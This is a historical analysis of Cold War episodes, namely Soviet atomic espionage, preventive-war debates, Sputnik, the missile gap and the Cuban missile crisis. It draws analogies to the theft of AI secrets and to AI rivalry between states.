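### The forecasts and the test

American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most likely have one by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in late 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country could build a bomb in five years.

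According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves knew that he had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too badly damaged for such a huge project. He was right about these obstacles but did not expect Stalin to sacrifice so much to overcome them. None of the forecasts Gordin examines explicitly allowed for spying, and Groves seems to have ignored it even though he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

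The test came nearly four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable. If spying saved the Soviets about two years, the CIA's estimate would still have been off by almost two years without it. An official who blamed the spies for the whole surprise would therefore have overstated the damage from the theft by about a factor of two. The same mistake would be easy to make in AI, where outsiders cannot be sure how good a rival's own researchers are.

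The Soviet government kept its test secret, partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons programme. But on 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and all the others had natural causes such as earthquakes. Further flights, rainwater samples and laboratory analysis confirmed that the particles came from a plutonium bomb. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that on 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts repeated their forecast of a first Soviet bomb in mid-1953. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

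At a closed hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would have found the best way to build a bomb "without a little assistance". The CIA's director answered that Soviet scientists were very capable. Both men were partly right, but Johnson had no evidence of theft beyond the speed of the Soviet programme.

### From the test to rearmament

The test revived American interest in the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion. Scientists at Los Alamos had worked on it during and after the war without finding a workable design. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union, having built an atomic bomb so quickly, might be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, opposed developing it, partly on moral grounds. Truman sided with the supporters and announced the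 programme on 31 January 1950.

Fuchs confessed to British investigators that same month, which Holloway thinks was too late to affect Truman's decision. After Fuchs was arrested in February, the physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that his information might have given the Soviet Union a head start and that the United States should hurry. Bethe replied in 1952 that the American ideas Fuchs knew about were wrong and would have misled anyone who used them. Soviet records later confirmed this.

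Truman's announcement also sped up Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had concluded in the summer of 1949 that one was probably possible, but Beria was busy with the atomic test and did not act on their recommendation. When American newspapers reported Truman's decision, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

Truman also asked for a study of what the Soviet test meant for American policy. Officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed it in April 1950 as NSC-68, a secret paper for the National Security Council. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a surprise nuclear strike on American territory by 1954 or 1955, and they recommended building up both nuclear and conventional forces quickly. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the recommendation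 seemed unrealistic until North Korea invaded South Korea that June. The American defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953.

The Soviet test led to the American hydrogen bomb programme and a plan for rearmament, which the Korean War made politically possible. News of the spying made the hydrogen bomb seem more urgent, but it mattered less than the test did to the programme and the plan. These effects are hard to separate completely because the events came within ten months of one another, and the communists won the civil war in China during the same period. But the theft seems to have changed American military policy mainly by helping the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner, and much less through the discovery that spies had helped.

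### The bomb and the invasion of South Korea

If the Soviet bomb also encouraged Stalin to support the North Korean invasion, as Burr thinks, then the theft contributed to a war. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin, and cites the historian Evgueni Bajanov's view that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". Haynes and Klehr claim more broadly that Stalin's diplomacy became bolder because he knew spying would soon end the American atomic monopoly.

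Holloway doubts that the bomb was the main reason Stalin approved the attack on South Korea. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind at the end of January 1950, and when Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese communists could now give more attention to Korea. Stalin had hardly any bombs at the time. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949 or for a third until late December.

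Stalin's refusal in September is strong evidence that having the bomb was not enough to persuade him. The bomb could still have made him somewhat more willing to take the risk once the Chinese communists had won. It may have mattered more in Beijing in 1950, when Chinese leaders debated whether to send troops to Korea. Those in favour argued that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the United States from using nuclear weapons against China.

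If Burr is right, Soviet atomic spying made war more likely by encouraging the Soviet Union and its allies. Most writers on AI worry more that the victim of a theft would attack the thief, as some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union.

### The American debate on preventive war

Soon after Hiroshima, people began arguing for using the monopoly before it ended. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and to threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way but was prepared for war if Stalin did not. Russell later denied that he had ever supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had favoured threatening it. His proposal matches the third route to war described earlier, in which a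 leader uses its advantage to force a settlement before it fades.

Some American officers argued for striking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their reasoning to older theories of air power, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force wrote in an official study of the bombing of Japan that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States. By that definition, an American attack would count as self-defence. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended changing the American definition of aggression so that the country could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to Truman with those passages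 marked. The wording of several of these proposals covered both preventive and pre-emptive attacks.

The loudest calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in a newspaper interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb, so an attack could only have stopped it from building more.

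NSC-68, which Nitze helped write that spring, considered preventive war and rejected it. It estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, leading to a long war that would devastate Western Europe. The paper also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that even more people in allied countries would doubt it was just, and that the United States would struggle to build a stable international order afterwards. But it did favor a pre-emptive American strike, if possible, once a Soviet attack was on its way.

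In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that thinking about preventive war was more widespread inside the American government than people later remembered. The title refers to the American nuclear advantage, which many officials expected to lose. Trachtenberg argues that the changing balance shaped policy even though nobody ordered a preventive war. In the winter of 1950 to 1951, American leaders were cautious about escalating in Korea because they feared that a wider war would catch them unprepared. By 1953 rearmament had made them stronger, and they were more willing to take risks there.

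The question of preventive war remained open after Truman left office. In September 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, wondered in a private memorandum whether an endless and ever more expensive arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. His administration formally rejected preventive war in late 1954, but the memorandum shows that a president, and not just a few generals, had considered it.

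### Why no preventive war followed

The most convincing reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early years is that it could not expect to win quickly. It had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Soviet leaders knew roughly how few it had because Fuchs had told them, according to Carnegie Quarterly. In 1949 an American military committee concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and might make its people more determined to fight.

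American planners also expected the Soviet army to occupy most of Western Europe while the bombing went on. Under the war plan the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, the Western allies would retreat to Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back, much as they had against Germany. Holloway describes a later study at Russia's main weapons laboratory, which found that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won the war. In the bargaining model's terms, war would have done great harm to the United States and its allies, and the United States would have had only a modest chance of a clear victory.

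The balance of power was also shifting slowly. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, by which time the American arsenal had grown much larger. One Soviet test did not end the American advantage, and American leaders had years to respond by building more weapons. In the model, a gradual shift leaves more room for peace than a sudden one. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, by contrast, a thief could turn a stolen AI system into a major military threat within months.

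American leaders did not learn of the theft in time to prevent the first Soviet bomb. They had known since 1945 that there were some atomic spies, but they did not know about Fuchs. Codebreakers identified him from a wartime Soviet message only shortly before Truman announced the test, according to *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books. American intelligence had no agents in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government had removed from its maps the town where scientists designed the bomb. A president who wanted to attack in 1948 would have had little idea where to aim and, if he believed the CIA, little reason to hurry.

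It is harder to judge how much moral objections mattered. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman was writing after deterrence had become the accepted policy, and that military planners before 1950 aimed to win a war. Even so, Truman did not adopt the changes that the Joint Chiefs brought to his attention, and NSC-68 listed public revulsion among the drawbacks of attacking. Practical and moral objections both weighed against attacking until at least 1950, so the record can't show which would have prevailed in a conflict between them. The debate of 1953 and 1954 comes closer to a test, because American forces were much stronger. By then, however, both countries were testing thermonuclear weapons, which made war likely to be far more destructive.

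### Hall's argument for ending the monopoly

Hall believed that he was making the world safer. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb if a depression followed the war. His wife, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, said he feared the United States might become "a very reactionary power" and use the bomb to dictate to other countries. Hall had seen fascism grow out of economic collapse in Europe and thought it could happen in America. He said he had planned only a brief meeting to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but he ended up giving them more.

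Sakharov, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights, also thought the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. The case for this view is strongest in the winter of 1950, when Chinese troops were driving American forces back in Korea. Without the theft, the United States would probably still have had a monopoly on the bomb then. So when Truman was under the most pressure to use it, he would have had less reason to fear starting a nuclear war.

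But Truman had other reasons to hold back. American studies found few good targets in Korea, the NATO allies strongly opposed using the bomb, and attacking Chinese cities would have widened the war. He had also been restrained during the American nuclear monopoly. His most open nuclear signal came in the Berlin crisis of 1948, when he sent bombers of the type that had attacked Hiroshima to Europe, but these planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. If the Soviet bomb did help persuade Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea, the theft helped create the crisis in which it might have restrained Truman.

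Hall's argument also depends on what happens while the monopoly is ending. Holloway finds that the test increased American anxiety before the Soviet Union had enough bombs to deter anyone. Matthews and Anderson made their proposals during that period. A balance between two large arsenals might be safer than a monopoly, as Hall hoped, but the two countries first had to get through several years when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had a few.

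## Sputnik and the American mobilisation of 1957 to 1961

On 4 October 1957, eight years after its first atomic test, the Soviet Union surprised Americans again by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This time it had not used secrets stolen from the United States. A "Sputnik moment" now means a visible achievement by a rival that convinces a country it is behind and moves it to act. The United States responded by spending more on science, education and weapons. It did not go to war, but some of the weapons later helped cause a nuclear crisis.

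### What the launch showed

Sputnik weighed about 184 pounds and carried a radio transmitter. American officials worried more about the rocket than the satellite. In August the Soviet government had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. A version of the same rocket launched Sputnik, so foreigners could now see that the Soviet Union had a very powerful one. But the launch did not show whether a Soviet warhead could survive its fall through the atmosphere or hit a target, how many missiles the Soviet Union had, or how quickly it could build more.

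The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said the launch had not surprised American intelligence. In November 1956 analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite at any time after November 1957, so they were wrong by about a month. Dulles attributed the Soviet speed partly to a decision to combine the satellite and missile programmes. The United States had kept its satellite programme separate to avoid delaying military missiles, and had never made being first a major aim.

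Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, admitted that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than American officials had thought. He also saw an advantage in the launch. The United States planned to photograph the Soviet Union from space, so it wanted other countries to accept that satellites could fly over their territory. Sputnik had already passed over almost every country, and none had protested.

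### Eisenhower and the public

At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that the satellite and the missile were "related only indirectly" (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). The next day he told officials who would face Congress and reporters that they should defend the existing satellite programme. When one adviser suggested planning to beat the Soviet Union to the next breakthrough, such as reaching the moon, Eisenhower replied that the United States could not try to outdo it in every branch of science, and that a military position the Soviet Union would respect mattered most.

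He was more worried in private than this suggests, but about a later period. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he said on 4 November that for the next five years bombers would remain the main means of attack and the United States could strike the harder blow. The dangerous period would come after that. Scientists had told him that the country was not behind but would have to make great efforts to avoid falling behind. Democracies seemed to him to make such efforts only in a crisis, and he did not think "government by crisis" was the right way to run a country. He thought that Americans would accept a heavy burden for a couple of years, but that this one might last for decades.

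The public reaction surprised Eisenhower's administration, according to NASA's notes on the documents. Time's *The Race to Come* described "a suddenly fretful and frustrated people", and by 7 November Eisenhower had heard that fear had spread through the population. A Gallup poll taken in Washington and Chicago soon after the launch showed less alarm. About half of those asked called Sputnik a blow to American prestige, but a majority still expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. The alarm was probably stronger in newspapers and in Congress, where Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, opened hearings on missiles and satellites in November.

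The administration then made matters worse by publicising its own satellite launch in advance. When engineers had to postpone the launch in early December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, the CIA director's brother, complained that the publicity had "a terrible effect" on foreign relations, according to minutes published by NASA. Two days after the postponement, the rocket exploded on its launch pad. The United States first put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, using an Army rocket. Eisenhower's view of the military balance proved largely accurate, but he had badly underestimated how much Sputnik would matter to people who could not see his intelligence reports.

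### The Gaither Report

The most alarming official document of the period came from a study that Eisenhower's government had ordered in April 1957, six months before Sputnik. More than ninety people contributed, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the study. The panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, was supposed to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. It concluded that the best protection was to deter an attack, which meant making sure that American bombers could survive one.

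The panel warned that a surprise attack could destroy the Strategic Air Command's (SAC) bombers on the ground, and that the Soviet Union might have 100 ICBMs ready by late 1959. According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, the panel wanted to spend $19 billion over five years on protecting SAC, building more missiles and strengthening forces for limited wars. It wanted to spend another $25 billion over the same period on shelters and other measures to protect cities and their inhabitants. Together these came to nearly $9 billion a year, when Eisenhower was trying to hold the defence budget at about $38 billion.

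He received the report on 7 November. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records him saying that the country must avoid both panic and complacency, and that Sputnik had perhaps been helpful. He also said that the Kremlin's leaders would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on their people, but that he could not. John Foster Dulles objected that if Americans built shelters and their European allies could not, the United States could "write off" those allies. Dulles also pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height.

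Eisenhower's officials followed the cheaper and more urgent parts of the panel's advice. In January 1958 only 157 of SAC's bombers, a tenth of the force, could take off with their weapons within the warning time for a bomber attack. The Air Force planned to raise this to a third by the middle of 1959. The Defense Department planned to produce 130 ICBMs by mid-1963, although the panel had asked for 600, and it rejected blast shelters for SAC. It expected to spend $2.64 billion above the $38 billion level over two years, or about 3.5 per cent a year. After the Soviet atomic test and the invasion of South Korea, by contrast, the defence budget had tripled.

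### What the shock made possible

Eisenhower and Congress created three lasting institutions and programmes in 1958. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to manage military space projects and other advanced research. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA, a civilian space agency built around an older aeronautics agency, opened on 1 October, and its spending rose from $145 million in the 1959 fiscal year to $744 million in 1961. Congress also more than tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, to $134 million.

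Much of the rest was already under way.

| Programme | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | Serious work began in 1954–55 | Larger planned force |
| Medium-range missiles | Officials were choosing between Thor and Jupiter | Eisenhower approved both |
| Scientific satellite | Announced in 1955 | Army rocket added |
| Spy satellites | Air Force had long been interested | Eisenhower approved the CIA's CORONA programme in February 1958 |
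| Federal aid for science education | Limited, and politically contentious | National Defense Education Act |
| Civilian space agency | None | NASA |

Sputnik probably made the most difference to education and civilian space research, because supporters of federal aid could now justify that aid as national defence. It made less difference to ICBM development. Eisenhower told the Gaither panel that serious work had begun when engineers saw how to make a nuclear warhead light enough for a missile, so the United States would have had ICBMs by around 1960 anyway.

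The rush was also wasteful. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study, that the US government simultaneously started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union, and that it could not plan its purchases rationally until it learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

### The missile gap

From late 1957 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. This "missile gap" did not exist. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and two documents from 1961 show how the official estimates changed.

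| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 ICBMs by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in place |

Even the last figure was slightly too high. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex.

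Analysts could track Soviet missile tests and knew a lot about them, but they knew very little about production or deployment. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them, so the analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would want to build them quickly. When they found no launch sites, they reasoned that the sites might be somewhere they had not looked, because the country was large and secretive. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range. Allen Dulles responded by setting up a permanent group to keep searching.

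Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The Air Force had its own reason to believe him, since it would get more money if the threat was large, and it predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted about 50, and even that was too high.

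Better evidence settled the question. The first fully successful CORONA satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 American U-2 spy plane flights had. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Air Force dissented and still put the number of Soviet ICBMs at about 50. By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and Bird and Bird think it had probably been ahead since 1959.

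The false forecasts were dangerous as well as expensive. One State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* considered whether a rapid Soviet build-up could give Moscow enough of an advantage in 1961 to impose its will on the United States. After that, American missiles in protected sites would make such an advantage much harder to gain. An American leader who expected the Soviets to gain this temporary advantage would have had a reason to launch a preventive attack in 1959 or 1960, although the balance was actually moving in America's favour.

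A similar mistake about AI might be harder to correct, because no photograph could show that a rival did not have a copy of a model's weights. Soviet missiles, by contrast, needed large launch sites that a satellite could photograph, and CORONA eventually covered enough of the country to show that most of the suspected sites were empty.

### Missiles in Europe

The United States planned to rely on two shorter-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, until ICBMs were available in large numbers. Thor and Jupiter could fly about 1,500 miles, so they had to be based near the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1957 a committee was still deciding which of the two to build. Sputnik became the main reason for building both. Eisenhower could resist pressure over prestige more easily than pressure over weapons, and on 10 October he told his officials to keep to their satellite plan but approved rapid development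 of both missiles.

Before Sputnik, Britain had agreed in principle to take Thor missiles, and it received 60. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile* says that talks with France about Jupiter missiles failed but that Italy and Turkey accepted them. Together, the two countries received 45.

These missiles stood in the open and needed time to fuel, so a Soviet attack could easily destroy them before launch. This made them more useful for a first strike than for retaliation, which Soviet planners had reason to notice. The National Security Archive (2023) describes them as obsolete and vulnerable by the time the United States removed them, and says the ones in Turkey had particularly angered Khrushchev.

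The United States put Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey to cover an expected period of Soviet superiority, which never came. The missiles were difficult to withdraw because the Italian and Turkish governments saw them as proof that the United States would defend them. The Kennedy administration secretly promised to remove the missiles to end the Cuban missile crisis, but it had to offer submarine patrols, aircraft and military aid before it could take them down in April 1963. If Sputnik had not interrupted the choice between Jupiter and Thor, the Defense Department might have cancelled Jupiter, though it could have offered Thor missiles to Turkey instead.

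### Why the shock did not lead to war

Writers on AI draw different lessons from these years. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* presents DARPA as a model for a national partnership between government and companies to build AGI. It lists the agency's successes but leaves out the missile gap. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control. Both views have some support, since Sputnik led the United States both to create ARPA (later DARPA) and to place missiles in Turkey.

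The United States had time to respond. Sputnik could not harm anyone, and the Soviet Union was years from having a large force of the missiles that launched it. In the bargaining model, a slow shift in power like this one leaves more room for peace. Eisenhower thought he had about five years, and the Gaither panel thought he had about two. Either was long enough to put more bombers on alert, and five years was long enough to put missiles in submarines. If a stolen AI system let a rival overtake the United States in months, new laboratories and student loans would come too late.

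The United States also had a large nuclear force, but it was less secure than the public knew. At the National Security Council meeting on 10 October, one official said diplomats at the United Nations had begun to see that the basic situation had not changed, because each side could still annihilate the other. The minutes of that meeting and the one on 7 November contain no proposal to attack the Soviet Union. But the weakness that the Gaither panel found in the Strategic Air Command could have made war more likely, because a commander whose bombers might not survive an attack has a reason to use them first.

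Robert Sprague, who took over as the panel's director when Gaither fell ill, thought he had met such a commander. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986), Sprague recalls telling General Curtis LeMay in September 1957 that not one SAC bomber would get off the ground in time. LeMay was unconcerned, saying he would learn from his own spy flights if Soviet bombers were gathering to attack and would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay answered, "it's my policy." Sprague found this reassuring and did not report it.

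Sprague was speaking almost thirty years later, and some of the interview is unreliable. He remembered Eisenhower making no comment at the meeting on 7 November, but the minutes show Eisenhower speaking at length. He also remembered a third of SAC's planes being in the air within a week, but government figures show only a tenth on alert two months later. Another member of the panel, Jerome Wiesner, remembered LeMay saying that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind, which is much less alarming. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room. LeMay's exact words are uncertain, but Eisenhower's decision to put more bombers on alert made sense on either account, because it reduced the damage a surprise attack could do and therefore the pressure to strike first.

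Eisenhower's calm helped too. He refused most of the missiles and nearly all the shelters that the panel wanted, but approved measures that made American forces safer. A president who shared the panel's fears might have spent much more and given Soviet leaders stronger reasons to build the force that Americans imagined. Eisenhower still approved both medium-range missiles within a week of the launch. But his restraint also slowed the search for evidence. Bird and Bird write that Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control led him to stop U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

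The United States responded to Sputnik with both investment and confrontation. Student loans, spy satellites and bombers on alert made it stronger or better informed without making Soviet leaders much more afraid of a surprise attack. Jupiter missiles in Turkey increased that fear much more. The same distinction would apply after an AI shock, when a government could spend money on research and security or on new ways to disable its rival's data centres.

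### How a stolen secret would differ

Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, and scientists could measure its orbit. Eisenhower had to respond in public within days, but everyone was arguing about the same event. After an AI theft, the public might know nothing about it, and officials could overestimate the damage as badly as the CIA overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

Americans also had nobody to punish for Sputnik, because the Soviet Union had done nothing illegal. They instead blamed their schools, the rivalry between the armed services and Eisenhower, which were problems they could try to fix at home. A theft of AI secrets has a culprit abroad, which makes retaliation seem fair and necessary, and a president who responded only with research grants would look weak. More research money would also not help much until the victim had stopped the leak. Some of the blame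 might still fall on a careless company or a disloyal employee.

A government that discovered a theft could keep it secret, a choice Eisenhower did not have with Sputnik. It could improve security and confront the rival privately, which would leave both governments more room to back down. But it would struggle to explain why it suddenly needed large sums of money or strict controls on AI companies. Sputnik gave Eisenhower public support for spending that he had found hard to get from Congress earlier that year.

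The secret might not last long either. At the end of the 7 November meeting, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the Gaither panel's findings stayed secret. Some panel members feared he would ignore their advice, and Sprague names two who arranged the leak, his co-director William Foster and Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68. Six weeks after the meeting, on 20 December, the Washington Post ran a headline, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*, about a secret report that described the United States as "in grave peril". Eisenhower then faced public alarm over a document he had not released, and he could not fully rebut it without revealing intelligence from his spy planes. A government that concealed the theft of an AI model would run the same risk, and the leak would probably come from the officials who most wanted it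 to retaliate.

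## Force against a rival's gain: Cuba, China, Iraq and Iran

American leaders had no chance to stop the first Soviet bomb or Sputnik. In other cases, governments learned of a rival's gain early enough to consider using force to prevent it. The United States faced this choice over Cuba in 1962 and China in 1963, the Soviet Union over China in 1969, Israel over Iraq in 1981, and Israel and the United States over Iran in 2025. They attacked only Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

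### Cuba: the missiles and the deadline

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose government the United States had tried to overthrow the year before. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to reduce the American lead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles, so the 40 launchers he planned to send would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could hit the United States. He meant to keep the missiles secret until November, when they would be ready.

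American intelligence nearly missed the missiles. In a formal estimate on 19 September, analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba because doing so would break with past Soviet behaviour. John McCone, the CIA director, disagreed but had no proof. For more than five weeks no U-2 photographed western Cuba, partly because officials feared losing a plane to new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. A U-2 photographed launch sites there on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them two days later.

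President Kennedy's analysts told him that the missiles could be ready within two weeks, and some sooner. They could not tell whether the nuclear warheads had arrived. Kennedy had a deadline, because once the missiles worked, a Soviet crew might respond to an attack by firing one. He had also publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against sending such missiles, so he would lose credibility if he accepted them.

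He kept the discovery secret for six days while he and a small group of advisers debated what to do.

| Option | Attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy alone | Lowest immediate risk of war | Missiles would become ready during the talks |
| Naval blockade | Stopped deliveries and gave Khrushchev time to back down | Left the missiles already in Cuba |
| Air strike | Might destroy the missiles before they were ready | Would miss some of them and kill Soviet troops |
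| Air strikes and invasion | Only military way to remove every missile | War with Soviet forces, and perhaps a Soviet move against West Berlin |

On the first day Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured an air strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, doubted that the missiles changed the military balance, since the United States had thousands of strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had a few hundred. The Joint Chiefs thought they changed it a great deal. But on 21 October their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy that a strike could destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles. McNamara wrote in his notes of the meeting that the known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of the total. On those figures, a strike would have destroyed at most 54 per cent of the missiles.

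Better photographs would not have solved this problem. Even if the Air Force had known where all 24 medium-range missile launchers were and had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have had only an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving missile could have destroyed a city.

Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. It took effect on 24 October, and the ships carrying the longer-range missiles turned back. The crews already in Cuba kept working, and by 28 October the CIA believed that all 24 launchers were ready. The deadline that had made an air strike seem urgent had passed without a strike. Khrushchev agreed that day to withdraw the missiles, in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

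Kennedy had six days to deliberate in private during the Cuban missile crisis, and he later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to decide in the first 24 hours. A president who learned of an AI theft from a newspaper would not have that time to think in private.

### How close Cuba came to nuclear war

On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended bombing Cuba within two days and invading a week later. American officials thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were about 42,000, with almost 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. American leaders did not learn until decades later that the warheads had been there. Soviet leaders had told their commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow, but probably nothing physical would have stopped him.

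Both leaders were also losing control of events. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the responsible missile site if this happened, but he decided to wait. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it.

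American destroyers in the Atlantic dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, said many years later that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm the captain. Other veterans of the voyage have questioned Orlov's account.

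According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security assistant, later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as high as one in a hundred. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid a nuclear war, as Bundy emphasised, but by 27 October much of the danger came from junior officers whom neither leader could supervise.

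### American plans against the Chinese bomb

Less than three months after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy was considering force against China, which had no nuclear weapons yet. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on and thought a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his government did much more than talk about using force. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

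American officials began exploring attacks before anyone had thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change. The CIA also wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, and it misidentified a plant at Baotou as a source of plutonium. Baotou actually made a uranium compound, and China was enriching uranium for its bomb at Lanzhou. Bombing Baotou might have caused some delay, but there was no plutonium production there to destroy. The analysts also admitted that China might have another, undiscovered reactor, in which case it could test a bomb "at any time".

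In February 1963 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might persuade or force China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. Their answer listed sabotage, a blockade, an invasion of the mainland by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks and the use of one small nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". He warned that China might retaliate and the war might spread, and that nobody could make China keep to the treaty even if it signed.

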